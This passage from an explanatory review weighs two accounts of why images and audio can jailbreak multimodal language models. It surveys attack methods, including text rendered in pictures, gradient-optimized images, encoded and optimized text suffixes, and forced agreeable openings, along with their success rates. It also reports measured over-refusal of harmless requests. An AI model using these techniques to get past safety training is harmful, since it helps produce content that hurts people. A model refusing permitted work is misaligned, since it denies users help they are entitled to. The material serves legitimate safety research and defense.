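# Cross-modal jailbreaks: failed generalization of safety training or ordinary adversarial vulnerability?

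## What is a cross-modal jailbreak, and what is disputed about it?

A cross-modal jailbreak is an image or audio input that gets an AI model to comply with a request it refuses in plain text. The models are language models that also accept images (vision-language models) or sound (audio-language models). Developers train them to refuse requests for harmful content, and a jailbreak gets around that training. Researchers have been finding jailbreaks that work through images since 2023, but they disagree about why these work. Some hold that models learned to refuse from text and that this training did not fully generalize to other formats. Others hold that images and recordings are easier to attack than text because an attacker can adjust them in tiny steps and search for a version that makes the model fail, as researchers have done with image classifiers for more than a decade.

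A chat model will usually refuse a typed request for a message that would trick people into giving up their bank passwords. A user can try to get around the refusal with an image in two ways. One is to put the request into the image, as written words or as a scene that stands for it, and type only a neutral question. The other is to type the original request unchanged and attach an image whose pixels a program has adjusted to make harmful answers more likely. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) used the second method, starting from a picture of a panda. The first method moves the harmful meaning out of the typed text, while the second leaves it there, in the same words that the model refuses when they are sent without the image. Much of the dispute depends on this difference.

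The effect can be large. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The requests succeeded 1.3% of the time on their own, 0.0% with a harmless, unrelated image added, and 28.4% with a composite picture that carried parts of the request. The other models they tested showed the same pattern, with one exception, but the size of the effect varied widely. A plain picture of the written request never succeeded on GPT-4o but succeeded 73% of the time on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model.

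### From pixels to the language model

A language model receives typed text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a row of numbers, and then does arithmetic on these vectors. Someone who types can therefore input only vectors that are in the table.

An image passes through two components before it reaches the language model. The first, an encoder, is usually an existing network that turns the pixels into vectors summarizing the picture. These vectors are in the encoder's own format, so the second component, the projector, maps them into the language model's internal vector space. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper behind the open model LLaVA, describes about the simplest projector possible, a single matrix. If X is the image and g the encoder, the encoder's output is Z =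 g(X), and the language model receives H = WZ, where training sets the entries of W. Each vector in H has as many entries as a word vector. The language model then processes the image and word vectors together and writes its answer.

More recent models keep this layout. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL joins an encoder and a two-layer projector to a text model from the Qwen3 series. The team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts together on far more data. The later Qwen3.5 learned from mixed text, images and video from the start. It still passes images through an encoder whose output joins the text stream, as described in *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a project built on Qwen3.5.

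In this design, a projected image vector need not match the vector of any word. An image can therefore put the language model into a state that no typed text would produce, which worries people who doubt that refusals generalize. A slight change to the pixels also changes the vectors only slightly, whereas changing a word changes them abruptly. An attacker needs this smoothness to search efficiently.

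Audio is mostly handled the same way. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) describes a speech encoder, an adapter that does the projector's job and may also shorten the sequence, and a language model. Systems that add hearing to an existing text model tend to pass continuous vectors to it. Models that learn speech and text jointly more often round the encoder's output to the nearest entry in a learned codebook, so that speech, like text, becomes a string of discrete tokens. A cascade instead runs speech recognition first and gives the language model only a transcript. A spoken request then reaches the model much as a typed one would, but without the tone of voice and with any recognition errors.

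Some models apply the codebook idea to pictures. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Chameleon, a family of models that turns each image into 1,024 discrete tokens. The rounding step hindered attacks less than expected, given that it breaks the smooth path from pixels to answer and so should leave an attacker no better off than with text. They searched for attack images using a smooth approximation in place of the rounding. When the real rounding was restored, images from the better of their two methods still worked on 47.5% of requests, while images from the other method stopped working altogether.

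### Safety training, refusal and access

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It does not reliably follow instructions, and it reproduces whatever abuse its training data contain. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe how developers usually address this. They fine-tune the model on tasks phrased as instructions, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is often a refusal. The network thus learns to refuse in the same way it learns to write summaries or code, and no separate filter screens its inputs.

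Commercial services may use classifiers to screen inputs or outputs, which makes results from hosted models harder to interpret. One family of image attacks succeeded on more than 80% of requests to GPT-4o but on at most 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that screening by the provider explains some of the gap.

What an attacker can do depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would make the desired answer more likely. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also uses a gray-box category for access in between. For example, an attacker might have the image encoder but not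 the language model behind it. An attacker without access to a closed model's weights can still optimize an image on an open model and then try it on the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when this works.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence is reported as attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that the model answers under an attack. These rates are hard to compare across studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that they count requests, not attempts, and that studies differ in how many attempts each request gets. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, the number allowed in one well-known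 study. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports both single-attempt and multiple-attempt rates. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its picture attacks succeeded on 15.1% of requests with a single attempt and on 40.9% in at least one of five attempts.

The choice of requests also affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and put each one to the model Llama 2 7B fifty times, using no jailbreak but increasing the randomness of its output. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. But the set included questions that a model has little reason to refuse, such as how adult websites charge their subscribers.

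Another language model usually judges whether a response counts as an answer, and its errors can distort the measured success rate. Suppose the true success rate is a, and the judge recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. The expected measured rate is then ta + f(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both comply half the time, with a judge that is right in 80% of cases for each. The measured rates would be 46% and 60%, because the judge undercounts successes for one model and overcounts them for the other. In practice, the judge that Chen and colleagues used agreed with human labels 80% of the time, and the success rates it produced differed from those of a second judge by up to 18 percentage points. Comparisons within one study that use the same requests, number of tries and judge are therefore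 much more reliable than comparisons between studies, though the judge may still err more on one model than on another.

### Three classes of input

Cross-modal inputs differ in what the attacker put into them. An attacker finds optimized inputs by running a search against a model, usually with gradients. These inputs may look like static or an ordinary photograph, and what they depict doesn't matter.

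Unoptimized but meaningful inputs are pictures or recordings that carry all or part of the request in a form a person could in principle work out, such as written words, a spoken sentence, a visual puzzle or a scene that implies the request. They work only if the model understands them. Azulay and colleagues found that many of their failed attacks failed because the model misunderstood the input, not because it refused, and they warn that such attacks may grow stronger as models get better at interpreting images. The distinction between these and optimized inputs is not always sharp. For their visual puzzles, Azulay and colleagues tried every combination of candidate pictures and counted a success if any of them worked, which is a kind of short search that needs no gradients.

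Adding a blank image to a request can act as a jailbreak on some models and make others refuse more harmless requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white canvas to harmful and harmless requests and tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all. The canvas clearly changed the models' readiness to refuse in 17 settings. In seven of these, the models refused less. One version of LLaVA went from refusing 61.8% of the harmful requests to refusing 29.3%. In the other ten, the models refused more, which increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The smallest Qwen3-VL model's over-refusal rate rose from 40.0% to 74.1%.

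### The two explanations

According to the generalization explanation, refusals fail because safety training on text does not extend to other input formats. A model can read a word in a photograph or understand what a scene implies because its general training covered such things, but the examples that taught it to refuse were mostly typed. This kind of failure is more broadly called mismatched generalization. Azulay and colleagues describe a "cross-modality alignment gap" and support the claim by comparing pictures with matched text controls, which are text-only versions of an attack that differ only in input format. If the picture succeeds where the text version fails, the format is the likely cause. The explanation also accounts for why many attacks need neither special access nor technical skill. It fits results on plain speech less well. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of tests for audio-language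 models, reports that refusal of harmful requests carries over from text to speech with little loss.

The optimization explanation is that images make it easier for attackers to search for inputs that break a model. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to make a network fail. Carlini and colleagues write that one can be constructed for almost any trained network and any chosen behavior. Image input brings this old problem into language models. Qi and colleagues calculate that a small color image, which takes up 32 token positions in the early vision-language model MiniGPT-4, can have about 10^362,507 different sets of pixel values, compared with 10^128 combinations for 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand. The size of this space does not make it easier to search, but pixel values are continuous, so attackers can use gradients to find inputs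 that work. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that text-only models can also be broken by such inputs, but that the text search methods of 2023 were too weak to find them. If they were right, refusals were no more robust in text than in images, even though they were harder to attack.

The two explanations can both be true, each for a different class of input, but the literature does not always distinguish them. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) classifies both pictures of written requests and gradient-optimized images as mismatched generalization. That category seems too broad. When an optimized image accompanies a typed request, the harmful words are in the text, where safety training covered them. A gap in coverage can explain the failure only if adding an unusual image is enough to take the model outside what it learned. Blank images are hard to explain on either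 account, because they contain no harmful meaning and are not optimized, yet they increase refusals in some cases and reduce them in others.

The two explanations have different implications for developers. If cross-modal jailbreaks work because safety training left out harmful images and recordings, adding them should largely fix the problem, and the refusals that models learned in text may be sound as far as they go. If the jailbreaks work because attackers can search for inputs that defeat a model, they can repeat the search after the model is retrained. Work on image classifiers gives little reason for optimism about stopping them, since Qi and colleagues noted in 2023 that defending those classifiers was still an open problem after a decade of research. The generalization explanation implies that anyone with a camera is a potential attacker, while the optimization explanation points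 to people with access to a model's weights. A new input format would start out unprotected under the generalization explanation, until developers had trained for it. Under the optimization explanation, the danger would depend on how easily an attacker could search that format, however much safety training the model had received for it.

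## What does each explanation predict?

The generalization explanation comes from research on text. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why chat models still answered harmful requests after extensive safety training. They proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and tested attacks based on each.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can set these goals against each other, for example by telling the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests on GPT-4. It complied with 22% under this attack, 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting,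 and 3% without an attack.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. The main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In plain text, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 each complied with at most one request in 32. In Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older and weaker OpenAI model, only because that model mostly could not read the requests. It complied with 3% of them, and 91% of its responses were confused or off topic.

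The example supports mismatched generalization less clearly than these figures suggest. GPT-4 refused the other 66% of the encoded requests, so its refusals partly carried over. The 34% also came from a version of the attack that asked for the answer in Base64. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with 9% or 16%, depending on the wording, and Claude v1.3 with 0% or 3%. Wei and colleagues suggest that an encoded answer helps the attack because refusals depend partly on the words a model has already written, and that the agreeable opening works for the same reason. Their main example of mismatched generalization may therefore work partly because of competing objectives. They also had no access to the training data of these closed models, so they had to infer from behavior what safety training had left out.

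They used these results to argue for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. They also did not expect larger models to solve the problem, since a larger model can read more formats. Training against particular attacks had helped only against those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests at least one other attack succeeded.

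Later models handle encoded text differently. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes a sample of reasoning in which its model o1 decodes an encoded request, recognizes it as an attempt to get around the rules, and refuses. The ability to decode, which had made GPT-4 vulnerable, here helped the model refuse. This is a single example, though OpenAI also reports that the training behind it generalizes well to unfamiliar cases. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that models could also refuse too much. They asked five models only to decipher texts, not to act on them. Averaged over four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 71% of the harmless texts exactly but only 46% of the harmful instructions, a gap they attribute to over-refusal. For GPT-4o the figures were 48% and 42%.

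### Average failure and worst-case failure

The two explanations of cross-modal jailbreaks make claims about different quantities. Let c(x) be the probability that a model complies when it receives the message x, meaning the typed words together with any image or recording. Let D be the range of ordinary harmful requests in some format, such as photographs of written requests, that people might produce without studying the model. The generalization explanation is a claim about an average:

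E[c(x)] is high for x drawn from D, while the same average is low for typed requests.

The optimization explanation is a claim about a worst case. Take one harmful request r, and let S(r) be the set of messages the attacker may send. This could be the typed request with any image at all, or only with images that differ slightly from a given photograph. The claim is then:

there is at least one x in S(r) for which c(x) > τ,

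where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. Carlini and colleagues used a definition of this kind when they asked whether models were "adversarially aligned", meaning aligned even on inputs built to break them.

Typed text may well contain inputs that break the model too, so the optimization explanation also has to claim that attackers can find such inputs efficiently when the format is continuous. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the arithmetic of repeated attempts to randomly drawn inputs. By that arithmetic, if one image in a million breaks the model, someone who tries a thousand random images has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker who searches with gradients might find one in far fewer than a thousand steps.

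### Rival predictions

These definitions lead to different expectations about experiments.

| What to check | Generalization explanation | Optimization explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Need for search | Ordinary pictures and recordings of a request work without any search | Ordinary inputs rarely work, and success rises with the effort spent searching |
| Matched text control | The picture works and the text version fails | What the picture depicts is irrelevant, and text fails too once text search is good enough |
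| Transfer | The same input works on many models that can read it | An input works best on the model used in the search |
| Added safety data | Examples in the new format largely close the gap, including for new requests | Training blocks known inputs, and a new search finds others |
| Small random noise | No effect while the input stays legible | Noise often disables the input |
| Internal recognition of harm | The model does not register the harm when the request arrives in the new format | The model registers the harm in the typed words, but the image steers it away from refusing |
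| Trend with capability | Attacks work better as models learn to read a format, and worse once safety training catches up | Larger models are no safer unless developers train them against such searches |

The best ways to tell the explanations apart are to check whether an attack needs search and to compare it with a matched text control. Azulay and colleagues built their pairs of visual and textual attacks for this kind of comparison. A fair control has to be as easy to read as the picture and hide the request equally well. It should also include an irrelevant image, because Zhang and colleagues found that blank canvases changed how readily models refuse. Optimized images have no natural text version, so the nearest equivalent is an equally strong search over text.

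Transfer between models is less decisive, because two models built on the same image encoder may share its weaknesses. An optimized image that works on both would therefore not refute the optimization explanation. Testing images with random noise can also mislead. Noise will often disable an image that only just breaks the model, but an attacker who keeps searching may find one that survives.

Internal recognition of harm is harder to interpret, because "refusals do not generalize" could mean either that the model misses the harm in a picture or that it detects the harm without connecting it to a refusal. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the refusal mechanism is missing when a request includes an image or is intact but bypassed. If it is intact, the generalization explanation can be right only if the model detects the harm.

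The prediction about safety data assumes that refusals spread from the training examples to similar requests. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, which studies agents that learn by imitating a teacher. They proved that, in a simple control problem, the best safe behavior can change much more sharply from task to task than the best behavior that ignores safety, and sharply changing functions are harder to learn from examples. They then trained a simulated drone and a language-model agent. Both imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on their training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher less well than the unsafe one. If the same holds across formats, added safety data could fall short even when the generalization explanation is right. It may not hold, though, because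 a request that deserves a refusal in text deserves the same refusal in a photograph, so the safe behavior does not change.

Most of the evidence on capability comes from text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that without safety training, larger models are not reliably more robust, although training on attacks works better on them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of a model that scores answers. One attack succeeded more often as size increased, and the middle size was generally the most robust. This fits the optimization explanation. But *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found, across more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, that more capable targets were harder for a given attacker to break. Its attackers were language models writing jailbreaks in words,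 so the result shows little about gradient search.

### Where the explanations overlap

A high average failure rate and a bad worst case are linked. If a model often complies with ordinary pictures of harmful requests, an attacker doesn't need to search for inputs that break it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out a less obvious link for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

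Take a photograph that a classifier gets right, add random noise of strength σ to every pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that it gets wrong. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. The distance from the original photograph to the nearest error is then

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy is much farther away, at a distance of σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For the small images in one of their datasets n is 3,072, which gives 5.54. So a classifier that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred also fails on some image more than twenty times closer to the original. The reason is geometric. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the surface of a sphere lies close to its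 equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass near the center.

The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues measured several networks and found errors at roughly the distances the formula gives. They also used a theorem that makes no assumption about the boundary. For any model with an error rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

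The theorem holds for any set of images, so it also applies to the images that make a model comply with a harmful request typed next to them. If random noise added to an image makes a model comply 1% of the time, then most of those noisy images have a working jailbreak close by. A failure that shows up in an average thus implies that small adversarial changes exist. But the existence of small adversarial changes doesn't imply a failure that shows up in an average. If the error rate drops from 1% to one in a billion, the distance to the nearest error given by the formula grows only from 0.23 to about 0.60, which is still a ninth of the distance between an image and a typical noisy copy of it. A model could therefore refuse the request with practically every noisy image tested and still have a jailbreak near each of them.

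The two explanations remain distinct because this argument is about random noise, while the generalization explanation is mostly about meaningful pictures and recordings. Robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, or training a classifier on adversarial examples, improved its robustness to noise but cut its accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast.

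Later work also suggests that ordinary and adversarial errors differ in kind. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a controlled visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With plentiful training data, ordinary errors lay near that boundary and were hard cases for people too. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the adversarial search was limited to images that the task could produce, 90% of these errors disappeared. On that evidence, tests on ordinary images would miss most of the errors that an adversarial search can find.

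Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a reason why small changes to an image can fool a network. They measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For a standard classifier of small images, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. They found the same mismatch in CLIP, an image encoder of the kind that early vision-language models used. A set that extends in almost every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. These results concern how a network classifies an image, but a jailbreak also has to change what the language model does next.

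### Two further candidates

Competing objectives could explain some cross-modal jailbreaks without any safety gap between text and images. Many image attacks give the model an ordinary task, such as solving a puzzle, and its training to follow instructions then favors an answer. If this is why the model fails to refuse, a matched text version of the task should work about as well. Competing objectives may also make optimized images easier to find. Carlini and colleagues noticed that once a model had begun a harmful answer, it continued without further pressure. The search therefore only has to find an image that gets the answer started, much as the agreeable opening does in Wei and colleagues' attack.

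The other possible explanation is damage to existing safety training. Developers often build a vision-language model by training an existing chat model further, which can weaken its refusals even when the added data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes a text-only version of the problem, in which two language models became more likely to answer harmful requests after training on mathematics problems, movie-review sentiment or code. The paper calls this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training.

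*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) looked for such damage in Llama 2 Chat 7B. The researchers filtered unsafe text and images out of the training data before teaching the model to use images. The attack success rate on text-only tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Over-refusal also fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%, so the model had become less ready to refuse in general. Its scores on other language tasks barely changed.

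The damage explanation predicts that a vision-language model will refuse less often than its parent even without an image. Researchers can test this by giving both models the same text requests. Damage cannot fully explain a cross-modal jailbreak, because by definition the model still refuses the same request in plain text. But it could weaken refusals so much that an image needs to have only a small effect to overcome them. On tests with images, the model that Lee and colleagues trained had an attack success rate of 96.2%. The gap between this and the 54.4% rate without images does not measure how much the images added, because the two sets of tests used different requests.

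## Does a continuous input make a model open to adversarial optimization?

The optimization explanation rests on an argument about image classifiers that predates chat models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a simple network can be easy to fool if it has a great many inputs and responds roughly in proportion to them. An attacker can then make thousands of changes that are each too small to see but together change the output substantially.

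### Gradients and dimension

Suppose a model computes a score from an image, such as how strongly it leans towards starting a harmful answer. Let x be the list of d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let s(x) be the score. For a small change δ to the image,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient, a list of d numbers giving the effect of each pixel value on the score. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every one of them by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by about

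ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|).

The software that trains networks can compute all of g in one backward pass through the model, which gives the attacker the best direction to change each pixel. In text, changing a word is a discrete jump, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

If a linear score, s(x) = w · x, has weights that are all of size 1/√d, some of them negative, the attacker can shift it by ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. This weight size is realistic. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that developers usually start training with weights of about this size, which keeps signals equally strong from layer to layer. If ε is 16/255, about 6% of the range from black to full brightness, the score shifts by about 0.6 with 100 inputs and by about 24 with the 150,528 values of a 224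 by 224 pixel color image.

Random noise of the same strength does far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is about 0.06, regardless of image size. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same difference in training. Their network for reading handwritten digits got 89.4% of adversarial images wrong. Two versions trained with random noise got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, while one trained adversarially got 17.9% wrong.

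Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the earlier expectation that the attacker's shift would grow in proportion to d. They showed that it grows in proportion to √d, because weights shrink as the number of inputs rises, and proved this for most common network designs before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training. It weakened and eventually vanished as they penalized large gradients more heavily, so high dimension made their networks vulnerable by default but not unavoidably.

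### What the linear case leaves out

Whether a shift of 24 is large depends on the image's original score. For a linear classifier, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that small changes suffice when |w · x| is much smaller than the length of w, which is 1 in the worked example. If the pixel values are unrelated to the weights, their contributions largely cancel and the original score stays around 1 or below, so a shift of 24 is much larger. But if most pixels carry evidence for the same class, the original score also grows with √d, and a larger image gives the attacker no advantage.

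Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised this objection and tested it. They enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, more than 50 times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The change per pixel needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits stayed about the same. They also created a task with images of 100 by 100 pixels, in which the left half was noise and the right half was all black or all white. The trained classifier ignored the noise, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the black half towards white, which anyone would notice. A classifier can therefore take a continuous input with ten thousand dimensions and have no adversarial examples.

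Deep networks are also nonlinear. Many consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a step in an adversarial direction crosses more of these pieces than a step in a random direction. It concludes that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient at the original image predicted the damage from an attack well. Both findings can hold if the gradient changes little from one piece to the next.

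Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on dimension in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They scaled the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. At each size they trained 16 combinations of classifier and defense and searched for the smallest change that would fool each one, measured as the average squared difference per pixel value. From the smallest size to the largest, the change needed to fool the most robust classifier at each size on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another.

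The number of pixels rose by a factor of 39. The squared change would have fallen by the same factor if the worked example described these classifiers exactly, and not at all if they behaved like the classifiers of enlarged digits. For the most robust classifiers, it fell by an amount between these two predictions, although for some of the weaker ones the change needed fell more than a hundredfold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not determine the cause. They showed that real image classes fill too little of the space of possible images for the best-known theorems about high dimensions to apply.

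They also found that making a classifier choose a particular wrong class took only slightly more change to the image than making it choose any wrong class, and that this difference shrank as images got larger. This matters for jailbreaks because an attacker needs a language model to write something the attacker wants, not just something different.

### Optimized images against language models

Qi and colleagues applied the same method to vision-language models. They collected a small set of hateful sentences, y₁ to y_m, and searched for an image x that minimizes

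−[log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_m | x)],

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes sentence y when it receives image x. In some runs x could be any image. In others it had to stay close to the picture of a panda. The finished image then accompanied a typed request that had played no part in the search. If the model complied with requests for other kinds of harm, the image had done more than teach it to repeat insults.

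The main test used MiniGPT-4, built on the open chat model Vicuna. The researchers wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. For comparison, they optimized text for the same objective and put it in the positions the image would have occupied. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied.

| Input added to the request | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
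|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimized panda, changed by at most 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimized image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimized text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The unrestricted image beat the optimized text in every category, although the text search used roughly twelve times as much computation. But in the first row, where the image is an ordinary picture of a panda, MiniGPT-4 already complied about half the time when asked for disinformation or for help with violence and crime. An attack that raises compliance from 50% to 84% is therefore overcoming refusals that were already weak.

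The last category is also very small. Its percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which fits three instructions with ten answers each. The small sample may explain why compliance there reached 73.3% when pixels could change by up to 32/255, then dropped to 53.3% when the limit was doubled.

A second test, with a better baseline, used 1,225 sentence openings chosen to draw out toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the models' continuations. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more thorough safety training than Vicuna, produced toxic text 9.2% of the time without an attack and 52.3% with an optimized image. For MiniGPT-4, the rate was 34.8% without an attack, 67.2% with an optimized image and 54.8% with optimized text. Continuing a sentence in a toxic way is a less serious failure than helping with a crime, but the LLaVA result shows that an image can overcome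 safety training that otherwise mostly worked.

Carlini and colleagues had a narrower goal, which was to find images that made a model write toxic phrases they had chosen. The search succeeded in 100% of cases on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They judged success with a simple word check, so the 100% refers to toxic output and not to compliance with harmful requests. The changes to the starting images were small, and LLaVA needed only about a third as much change as the next most vulnerable model. All four models take continuous image input, so other features of their design must account for the difference.

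### Did text resist, or did the searches fail?

The text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried did much worse. The better of two existing methods made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic text in at most 8% of cases. Either Vicuna was robust to optimized text, or the methods were too weak to find inputs that would break it.

To find out which, they tested the methods on problems with known solutions. Using GPT-2, a small, older model that takes little compute to run, they searched by brute force for short inputs that made it write a very unlikely next word. They then asked each method to find any input with the same effect. The better method solved 11.1% of the problems and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the methods solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because they missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure to break a model is not enough to show that it is robust. This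 result was the main support for the conjecture that a better search would break text-only models too.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) soon confirmed this. Its attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search uses gradients to shortlist replacements for individual tokens, then tests candidates from the shortlist and keeps the best. Gradients therefore give some guidance even though text is discrete, but the search has to run the model to check each candidate.

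The search found a working string for 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B and for 56 of 100 on Llama 2 7B Chat. A single string, optimized on 25 requests at once, worked on 98% of new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. Some strings also worked on closed models that were not used in the search.

One string broke Llama 2's refusals on 84% of new requests, so at least 84% of those requests have a string that works. Yet when the researchers searched separately for each request in a similar set, they found a string for only 56%. The lower figure reflects the limits of the search more than the strength of the refusals.

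Optimized text may have done badly on MiniGPT-4 partly because Qi and colleagues' text search aimed for hateful sentences instead of agreement to the request. They used a search method based on AutoPrompt, which was published in 2020. When Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt with their own objective, it succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna 7B and 45% of requests to Llama 2. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different sizes of Vicuna, different requests and different judging. Qi and colleagues had warned that better text search might close the gap between text and images.

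### Images made of discrete tokens

Rando and colleagues compared attack images with optimized text on Chameleon, a model that turns images into discrete tokens. They replaced the rounding step in that conversion with a smooth approximation, which they left in place for this comparison. Images optimized separately for each request succeeded on 70.0% of requests with one approximation and 71.3% with another. Text strings found with the method of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 63.8%, and the requests alone on 2.5%. Finding the images took about a third as much computation as finding the strings, even though an image takes up about fifty times as many tokens as a string.

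This comparison favors images, because the approximation is not part of the real model. With the real rounding step, even the better method reached only the 47.5% given earlier, while the text strings already consisted of real tokens. So among inputs that someone could actually send to Chameleon, text attacks did better than image attacks. The image results also depended heavily on the search setup. Changing the target answer raised one method's success rate from 13.8% to 71.3%.

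Rando and colleagues then tested Circuit Breakers, a defense that retrains a model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers. Although it was trained only on text, it cut the success rate of optimized strings from 63.8% to 10.0%, and of optimized images to 0.0% and 3.8%, even when the attacker searched against the defended model. This suggests that strings and images produce similar internal states, and that the weakness is not specific to image input. But part of the drop may come from damage to the model, which often produced gibberish and refused only about two-thirds of the requests that came with an optimized image.

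### Does continuity create the weakness or make it cheaper to find?

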